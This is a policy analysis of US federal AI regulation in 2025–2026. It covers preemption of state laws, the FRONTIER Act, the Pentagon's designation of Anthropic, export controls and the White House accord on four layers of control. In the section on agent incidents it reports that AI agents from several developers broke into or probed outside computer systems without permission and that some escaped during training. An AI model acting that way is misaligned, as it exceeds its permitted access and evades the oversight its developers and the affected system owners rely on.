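On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In the draft, the commission treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Taken literally, this adds little, since any state law gives way where it conflicts with valid federal law. It is harder to show that such a scheme exists for AI, because the commission's main statute bans unfair and deceptive business practices and does not mention AI.

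EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That is true of a policy statement, which only announces the commission's reading of the law, a reading judges can reject. The claim is too broad if it also covers regulations, which can override state law when Congress has authorised them. On 29 November Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress legislated.

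### The June 2026 draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Unlike the earlier attempts, it offered federal safety duties in return for preemption. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety information, report incidents and undergo outside audits. According to LawAI, it would also have moved CAISI out of NIST, given it $100 million a year and put it in charge of the audit system.

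For three years, the ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). States could still have regulated what happens after a model is deployed and kept laws that apply to everyone. The ban would have reached beyond frontier safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said it would cover a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

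Software industry groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the union federation AFL-CIO objected to the preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption. They feared that technology companies would use it in court against state laws the draft was not meant to affect.

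### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft and introduced the frontier safety part on 23 July as the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden used for reporting. Duties are tiered by company size, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

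| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a federally licensed verification organisation |

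The bill concerns catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model assisting with weapons, engaging in serious misconduct without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

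If the Secretary of Commerce found such a risk imminent, he could suspend a model's training, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if he made a fresh finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. No federal agency had a power like this in 2024. Section 8 would also bar the president and every other federal official from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way.

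Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that put "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, decide what AI they buy and enforce laws that don't target AI developers. California's rules on training data would probably survive unless a court tied them to catastrophic risk.

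The July bill's ban on state AI laws covers fewer subjects than the June draft's did, but it is permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the lack of an expiry date and to letting developers judge for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justify releasing it.

Some of the wording could lead to disputes in court. A state might argue that duties it enacted years ago are not "new". Trahan's office meant the clause to cover existing laws, since its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives those of California, New York and Illinois as examples. Section 9 also defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold. The parts on audits and disclosure depend on "catastrophic risk", a term the bill ties to frontier models, but the part on incident reporting covers safety incidents with any "AI model". A state might therefore be unable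 to require incident reports from a small developer that has no federal duty to file them.

The Commerce Department could raise the federal 10^26 threshold by regulation but could not lower it. This is a mistake if developers keep learning to train more capable models with less computing power, because a dangerous model could then fall below the threshold.

Many safety advocates still liked the bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Trahan's office. Other contributors wanted changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

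### The move to floor preemption

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won both houses of the next Congress, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. It replaces section 9(b) with floor preemption, which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors with few people involved. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text.

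### One state audit law under each version

Suppose a state requires every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to hire an independent auditor every six months. The auditor checks how the company manages catastrophic risks and sends a report to the state's attorney general.

| Federal measure | What happens to the state audit |
|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium, Senate version | Suspended for ten years if the state takes the broadband money |
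| Order 14365 and the FTC's proposed statement | Stays in force unless a court rules against it; the state may lose broadband money |
| June 2026 draft | Suspended for three years, or longer if Congress renews the ban |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Barred from the day the act becomes law, with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act with floor preemption | Probably survives, because it is stricter than a yearly federal audit |

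Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, state audits would stop immediately, but a large developer would have up to a year to hire its first federally required auditor. A company that had trained a frontier model but spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years would face no audit, because the federal audit requirement would not apply to it and states could no longer impose their own. Congress could fix both problems by delaying section 9 until federal audits start and limiting it to companies that federal law covers.

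If the state instead required hospitals to audit the AI they use on patients, the law would survive the June draft and both versions of the FRONTIER Act.

A floor raises a different problem, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the state's auditor comes every six months, more often than the federal one, but covers less, checking only for help with biological weapons. A judge who compared the two laws one requirement at a time might keep the six-month schedule, while a judge who compared them as a whole might throw out the state audit. Trahan will have to specify who decides, and how.

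### One national standard or fifty

Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies need one set of rules nationwide. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he warns that states may define AI products differently and that the cost of complying falls hardest on small businesses, some of which may withdraw from states with demanding rules. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions.

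This argument is stronger for ordinary business uses of AI than for frontier safety. The frontier rules apply only to companies that train enormous models, so they mostly don't affect small businesses. The main state frontier laws also resemble one another, and Obernolte and Trahan appear to have borrowed from them. Schruers's examples include state laws that require age checks while restricting the data needed to do them. The FRONTIER Act would not solve that problem, because it expressly lets states keep age-verification rules.

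A better reason to want a national standard for frontier models is that a developer trains a model once and sells it across the country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. The federal government also has the classified knowledge needed to judge some weapons risks. Fiefia partly agrees, since he wants Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to handle matters such as deepfakes and fraud.

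He and other defenders of state authority reply that Congress has had years to act. They argue that states can try different rules, show Congress which ones work, and respond faster to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", Fiefia said of the June proposal. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

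Under floor preemption, a developer might have to satisfy both Washington and several stricter states. Supporters of a national standard could object that states will always have a reason to keep legislating, and that companies will not accept strong federal duties without uniformity in return. This objection is serious, but a high federal floor would also give states less reason to legislate. Butler proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections nationally and leave the courts to settle any remaining direct conflicts.

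On catastrophic risk, a national standard seems preferable to state laws if it is at least as demanding and takes effect before they lapse. The 2025 moratorium had no such standard. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to meeting these conditions, but as introduced it would displace state audits too early.

### Prospects for a statute

The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). One competitor is a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, which would also override some state laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued in June that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches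 of the federal government involved. That is truer now than in June, because Democrats are about to control Congress and Trump can veto its bills. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect one either. Schruers expected some federal action but was unsure how comprehensive it would be.

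## Has the federal government restrained AI developers since the turn?

The federal government largely left AI developers to themselves in 2025 but intervened more in 2026. In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from all defence business, and in June an export-control directive led the company to switch off two of its models for everyone. Federal officials have also asked for early access to new models, demanded documents from two developers and obtained promises from six companies. They have not imposed a general safety rule on developers.

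| Intervention in 2026 | Legal authority | Trigger | Demand | Duration | Outcome by late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, February and March | Two procurement statutes | Anthropic kept two limits on military use | Removal of its products from defence work | No end date | One court struck it down, another upheld it |
| Order 14409, 2 June | The president's power to instruct agencies | Models' growing skill at cyberattacks | Up to 30 days' early access, if the developer agrees | No end date | Companies have seen the framework, the public has not |
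| Export-control directive, 12 June | Export-control law | An alleged weakness in safeguards | An end to foreigners' access | About 18 days | Anthropic switched off two models, then restored them |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Consumer-protection law | Possible violations by AI companies | Documents and testimony | Still open | No public finding |
| White House accord, 29 September | None | Growing alarm about AI agents | Four layers of control | No end date | Six companies signed voluntarily |

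### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude's use and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

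Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first use and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in the second. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to stop uses it objected to.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to collect reports on training runs, to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger, while the second treats it as essential to national security.

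Anthropic refused. A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors not to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it had nothing to do with defence. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting ties within days. The government did not rebut evidence that the measures could have cost Anthropic several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

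Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One statute, section 3252 of title 10, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems when an "adversary" might sabotage them. The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By August the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had also undermined his own memo by emailing Amodei, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

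Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that no statute allowed Hegseth to order contractors to boycott the company. She rejected the claim that Trump's instruction violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

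The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and on 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under it by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252 as requiring a bad motive, but held that the 2018 act has no such requirement. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act also requires a bad motive.

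The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin says the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The refusals are therefore weak evidence about the version built for national security work.

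On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, argued that it would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Anthropic can still sell to the rest of the government.

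The designation was a severe intervention, but it did the opposite of safety regulation by penalising a developer for keeping two safety limits. The appeals court majority stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. A defence secretary could make the same argument against any of them if he could show a reasonable fear that refusals would obstruct military work.

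The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the military fights. That is a good reason to buy from a supplier that sets fewer conditions, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. The argument does not justify ordering every defence contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic.

### The June order on early access

Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing amid worries about overregulation. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Earlier drafts had asked developers for 90 days of early access to their models, but Trump cut the period to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

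Little else seems to have changed. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vance called the shorter period "a minor win" for the industry and its advocates, such as David Sacks.

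The full text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. The part that concerns developers works in four steps:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
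2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days end when partners get the model, although many people assumed they ended at its public release. If a developer gives a model to officials on 1 September, to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials will have had it for two months before its public release.

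A developer can also decline to take part. Trump wrote that nothing in this section of the order authorises a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval for new models. Biden's compulsory reporting duty covered only information, whereas under Trump's order officials can get access to the model itself if the company agrees.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", Newsday reported. He was right that Trump was resuming work he had abandoned, but the order did not restore the mandatory requirements for companies.

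The framework was due by 1 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials reviewed a draft on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House finalised the framework later that month but did not release the text.

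Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published cyber benchmark could help attackers, and developers might train their models to score just below the threshold. But neither concern explains why the White House would hide the procedure, including what officials do when a model tests badly.

### The directive that switched off Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed that order, the administration issued an export-control directive on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials wanted to limit foreigners' access because of the weakness that Anthropic's partners had reportedly found in its safeguards. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

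Shutting the models down was probably the only quick way to comply with a limit on foreigners' access. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, and a company that sells its models over the internet does not know the citizenship of most of its users. Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship of its customers, and perhaps of its own employees, before restoring their access.

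The administration withdrew the directive about 18 days later. Forlini recounts that officials worked with Anthropic during that time to strengthen the models' security.

The strongest evidence against the claim that Washington withdrew is that Trump's officials, unlike Biden's, in effect took a frontier model off the market. They did so without a new statute, using export controls, which let them act quickly and target a particular product, as they had done with Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

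But export control is an awkward way to deal with unsafe software, because it mainly restricts who may have a technology. If Anthropic had been able to identify and exclude its foreign users, an American who wanted to misuse the models could have kept using them, with the same weakness in their safeguards.

The directive also gave other developers little idea of what to do differently. The benchmark and framework from the June order did not exist yet, and no federal rule specified how strong companies' safeguards had to be. This supports the complaints executives made to Politico that month about Trump's improvised oversight. Under Biden's order, Anthropic would have had to report its test results but could have kept selling the models.

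Other developers cooperated with officials that summer. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Both companies already had testing agreements with CAISI, so they might have done this anyway. But after June every developer had a good reason to satisfy officials before a launch, so nominally voluntary access had become harder to refuse.

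### The response to the agent incidents

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that their AI systems had broken into or probed outside computer systems without permission. In response, the administration relied mainly on promises from the companies and did not issue another directive like the one in June.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the firmest legal basis for its response. It was already investigating AI companies for possible violations of consumer-protection law, and Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. Lau and colleagues report that in October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on their safeguards and recent security incidents. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

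Consumer-protection law could apply to a developer that exaggerated its safeguards to customers, but it is poorly suited to an agent that escapes during a training run, before the company has sold it to anyone.

On 26 October Anthropic filed papers for a planned stock-market listing and warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Axios thought the demands for testimony appeared to confirm this. The demands are some evidence of it, given what happened in February, but the commission had also subpoenaed OpenAI, and investigators do not always question both companies at the same time.

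**The accord.** On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or gaining access they should not have;
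- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes any faults;
- an independent external auditor that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The accord improves on Biden's 2023 commitments in some ways. It covers training, when some of the agents got out, and gives outside auditors and company directors defined jobs. But Biden's officials had presented their commitments as a bridge to binding rules, while Trump called his approach "self-policing". The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the six.

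The signatories also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", which could expose them to antitrust suits. Four subscribers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI that month, claiming that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown in AI development, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A federal statute could set the standards so that competitors would not have to agree on them among themselves. The accord relies on independent auditors but does not create a federal system to vet them. California had passed laws that month to certify AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

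On the same day, Trump signed the order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. Older regulations and contracts keep their wording. Officials had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition for Congress. A poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that 53 per cent of respondents preferred the old term and 9 per cent the new one. By November an Air Force command had a "data and super intelligence officer", according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The order puts no duty on developers, but it makes federal documents harder to read for anyone interested in superintelligence in the older sense.

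On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. Its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, whose FTC is investigating two of the accord's signatories. They are to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton promised a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Trump might use the report to propose new rules, but in September he pledged that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

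The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force's targets include foreign states, criminal organisations and companies engaged in fraud. It can help prosecutors punish misuse of AI under existing law, but it does not set safety standards for developers.

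Congress did not restrain AI developers either. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Fast-tracking usually needs the consent of every senator, so a single objection can stop a bill that most of them support. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how the bills would have done in an ordinary vote.

### Case by case or by general rule

The administration has shown it is willing to intervene against particular developers, sometimes very forcefully, but it has not shown the same willingness to regulate safety through general rules, meaning duties written in advance that apply to every company in the same position. Of the five interventions in the table, only the accord sets out general safety practices, and it is voluntary. The June order sets a general threshold for dangerous cyber abilities but requires nothing of a developer whose model crosses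 it.

The administration is willing to set general rules for AI developers when it is buying their products. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, and Trump had already set terms on political neutrality for the language models that agencies buy. Both rules limit the restrictions or values a developer can attach to a product it sells to the government, but neither requires the developer to make its models safer.

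One advantage of acting case by case is that officials can respond within days to a danger nobody foresaw, while Congress may take years to pass a statute that then addresses the wrong problem. Some safety advocates want to keep this flexibility. When Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI objected that it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than under current law. The draft would have required Commerce to show in court a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe before blocking a model.

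But a power that officials use only when they choose does little to make developers careful in advance. A company can't design its safeguards to meet an unwritten standard. It may also hesitate to report a weakness if the likely result is an order that takes its product off the market. A rule could require the report and specify what happens next.

Case-by-case action also makes it difficult to tell safety measures from punishment. Both of the government's most forceful interventions targeted Anthropic, and a judge found that the first was retaliation for the company's public criticism. The second, the June directive, was not necessarily retaliation. Officials had been discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model since April, and the administration lifted the restriction once the company had strengthened its security. The milder response to OpenAI's agents does not prove favouritism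 either, since an export control would not have suited an accident during testing very well. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether officials would have treated another company's model the same way.

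## How long do federal AI policies last?

Biden's main AI order lasted 448 days, from 30 October 2023 until Trump returned to office. Most executive orders last much longer, and some federal AI policies have already survived two changes of party. These are mostly statutes or policies that both parties want, such as technical standards and limits on China's supply of chips. So far, duties on American frontier developers have been neither written into statute nor supported by both parties.

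### What it takes to undo a policy

An executive order is the easiest policy to undo because only the president has to agree. A president can generally amend, repeal or replace any predecessor's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). He doesn't have to publish a draft or take comments, and his staff can write the revocation before he takes office. Opponents will also find it hard to sue. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript by the political scientist Sharece Thrower, judges cannot review executive orders under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging an agency's decision.

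Some orders are therefore repeatedly revoked and reinstated. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in February 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Clinton, the younger Bush and Obama each acted within six weeks of taking office.

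Agency guidance takes slightly more work to undo, because someone has to write a replacement. The Office of Management and Budget took 70 days to replace Biden's two memoranda on the government's own use of AI.

Repealing a regulation normally takes the same steps as writing one, and a judge can reject the repeal if the agency's reasons are poor. Congress can cancel a recent regulation faster under the Congressional Review Act, with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, so regulations from a president's last months are at risk. An agency can also stop enforcing a regulation it has not repealed, as Commerce did with the AI diffusion rule.

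The government can usually end a federal contract for its own convenience, but it has to pay for work already done and find another supplier. Practical reasons like these are why Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products. The testing agreements between developers and CAISI are easier to end because neither side is legally bound.

A federal institution is harder to close if Congress created it. The AI Safety Institute had no statute of its own, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could change its name and tasks with a press statement. Closing an agency that Congress created, or repealing a statute, takes an act of Congress. The bill must pass both houses, which usually requires 60 votes in the Senate, and then needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

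Revoking an order does not always undo its effects. In 2015 Obama recalled some military equipment from local police, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the police did not get the equipment back because the Defense Department had scrapped most of it. Biden's AI reporting requirement had much less lasting effect. Officials kept the reports they already had, but these contained little about models companies had not yet planned.

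### Federal AI instruments since 2019

The table leaves out Trump's AI orders since January 2025, because none of them has yet faced a new president.

| Instrument | Start | End | Cause of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859, on American leadership in AI | February 2019 | None under Biden | |
| Order 13960, on the government's use of AI | December 2020 | None under Biden | |
| National AI Initiative Act, a statute | January 2021 | Still in force | |
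| Export controls on AI chips for China | October 2022 | Still in force, looser since January 2026 | |
| Order 14110, Biden's main AI order | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | Revoked by a president of the other party |
| AI Safety Institute, under that name | 1 November 2023 | 3 June 2025 | Renamed by the new administration |
| Budget office memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18 | March and October 2024 | April 2025 | Replaced on the new president's instructions |
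| AI diffusion rule | 13 January 2025 | Unenforced from May 2025, repealed November 2026 | Dropped by the new administration |
| Order 14141, on federal land for data centres | 14 January 2025 | 23 July 2025 | Replaced by the new president |
| Order 14144, on cybersecurity | 16 January 2025 | Amended June 2025 | |
| Block on sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | April 2025 | July 2025 | Reversed by the same administration |
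| Export directive on two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | About 30 June 2026 | Withdrawn by the same administration |

Biden left Trump's first two AI orders in place, probably because he had little reason to object to them. According to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, Trump had used them to promote "trustworthy" AI in government and American leadership in technical standards. In Order 14110, Biden gave agencies' new chief AI officers some of the duties Trump had created in 2020.

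Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, as part of the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, and the House voted to override him on 28 December, followed by the Senate on 1 January 2021. Four years later, the White House used the act's definition of AI in Order 14179. The act shows how durable a statute can be, but it puts no safety duties on developers, so it doesn't show how a contested safety law would fare.

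The chip controls on China are the best evidence that a demanding rule can survive a change of party. They reduced Nvidia's sales, and Trump loosened them, but he kept the licensing system because his officials, like Biden's, wanted to limit China's computing power.

Policy can also change quickly without an election, as it did on the H20. In a larger shift, Trump ended mandatory reporting by developers in January 2025, but by June 2026 he was asking the same companies for early access to their models.

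Order 14110 was short-lived partly because of its timing. Biden signed it 33 months into a four-year term, less than 15 months before a new president could revoke it. If he had signed it in his first month, it could have lasted nearly four years, even if it had faced the same opponents.

### Research on how long orders survive

Political scientists have studied why presidents issue executive orders much more than how long the orders last. An early exception, Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), examined the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower used survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. For each order still in force, the analysis estimates the risk that a president will revoke it in the next period. She tested whether that risk depended on features fixed at signing, such as an order's legal basis,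 and on political conditions that changed later.

Thrower found that presidents were less likely to revoke an order if the president who issued it had faced an opposing Congress, if it rested on authority from a statute, or if it concerned foreign policy. They were more likely to revoke the orders of presidents whose politics differed greatly from their own. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she suggests that orders made during conflict with Congress last longer because they are of higher quality and have broader support.

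*Between Two Fires* covers 2,951 executive orders issued between 1955 and 2013, excluding ceremonial ones. Presidents revoked 972 of them (33 per cent) and substantially amended 330 (11 per cent). In an average year, an order had a 1.1 per cent chance of being revoked. If that risk stayed constant, an order would have an even chance of lasting about 63 years.

With other conditions equal, the odds of revocation were 86 per cent lower when the party opposing the president controlled Congress. An order with a yearly risk of 1.1 per cent when the president's party controlled Congress would have a risk of about 0.16 per cent when the opposing party did. The odds were also 83 per cent lower when public disapproval of the president was 46 per cent than when it was 28 per cent. Thrower's explanation is that Congress can punish a president through hearings, budgets and delays to nominees, and that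 an unpopular president is less able to risk provoking it.

James Pfiffner and Josh Lee counted the orders new presidents reversed in their first 30 days. According to the Schar School's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017), nine presidents reversed three or fewer, and Obama reversed the most, with eight. The yearly average also changed little after the White House changed party.

This research applies only partly to AI. Republicans held the House when Biden signed Order 14110, a condition that usually goes with a long life for an order. The order also relied on the Defense Production Act, but that act dates from 1950, and Thrower's measure of statutory authority counts only laws passed within the previous year. In January 2025, a president of the other party who had promised to revoke the order took office, and his party controlled both houses of Congress. Her findings suggest a high risk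 of revocation in those circumstances.

The averages are a poor measure of that risk because they cover orders on every subject, most less disputed than AI safety, and the data end in 2013. Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda on his first day back, compared with Obama's record of eight orders revoked in a month. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents since 2001 seem to have issued more orders early in their terms, partly to deal with their predecessors' orders. Trump signed Order 14179 and his other 2025 AI orders while his party controlled Congress, so a Democratic president in January 2029 might treat them much as he treated Biden's.

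### The odds of surviving an election

Invented but plausible numbers can show what this means for a plan that needs years of oversight. Suppose each presidential election has a 50 per cent chance of changing the party in the White House. An order has a 20 per cent chance of surviving a change of party and a 90 per cent chance if the same party stays in power. Its chance of surviving one election is:

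0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

If the second election has the same odds and does not depend on the first, the chance of surviving both is:

0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30

Any plan that needs eight years of steady oversight has to last through two presidential elections. If it relies on one executive order, that order has about a 30 per cent chance of surviving both. This estimate assumes that the White House changes party less often than it has recently. It changed party after five of the seven elections from 2000 to 2024, and at that rate the order would have a 40 per cent chance of surviving one election and a 16 per cent chance of surviving two.

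A plan may also need several orders at once, for example one on reporting, one on testing and one on the security of model weights. A new president who dislikes one of them will probably dislike the others. Suppose each still has a 20 per cent chance after a change of party and a 90 per cent chance otherwise, independently once the election result is known:

0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.37

All three survive two elections about 14 per cent of the time. A statute whose chance of surviving an election is 95 per cent after a change of party and 99 per cent otherwise would survive two elections 94 per cent of the time.

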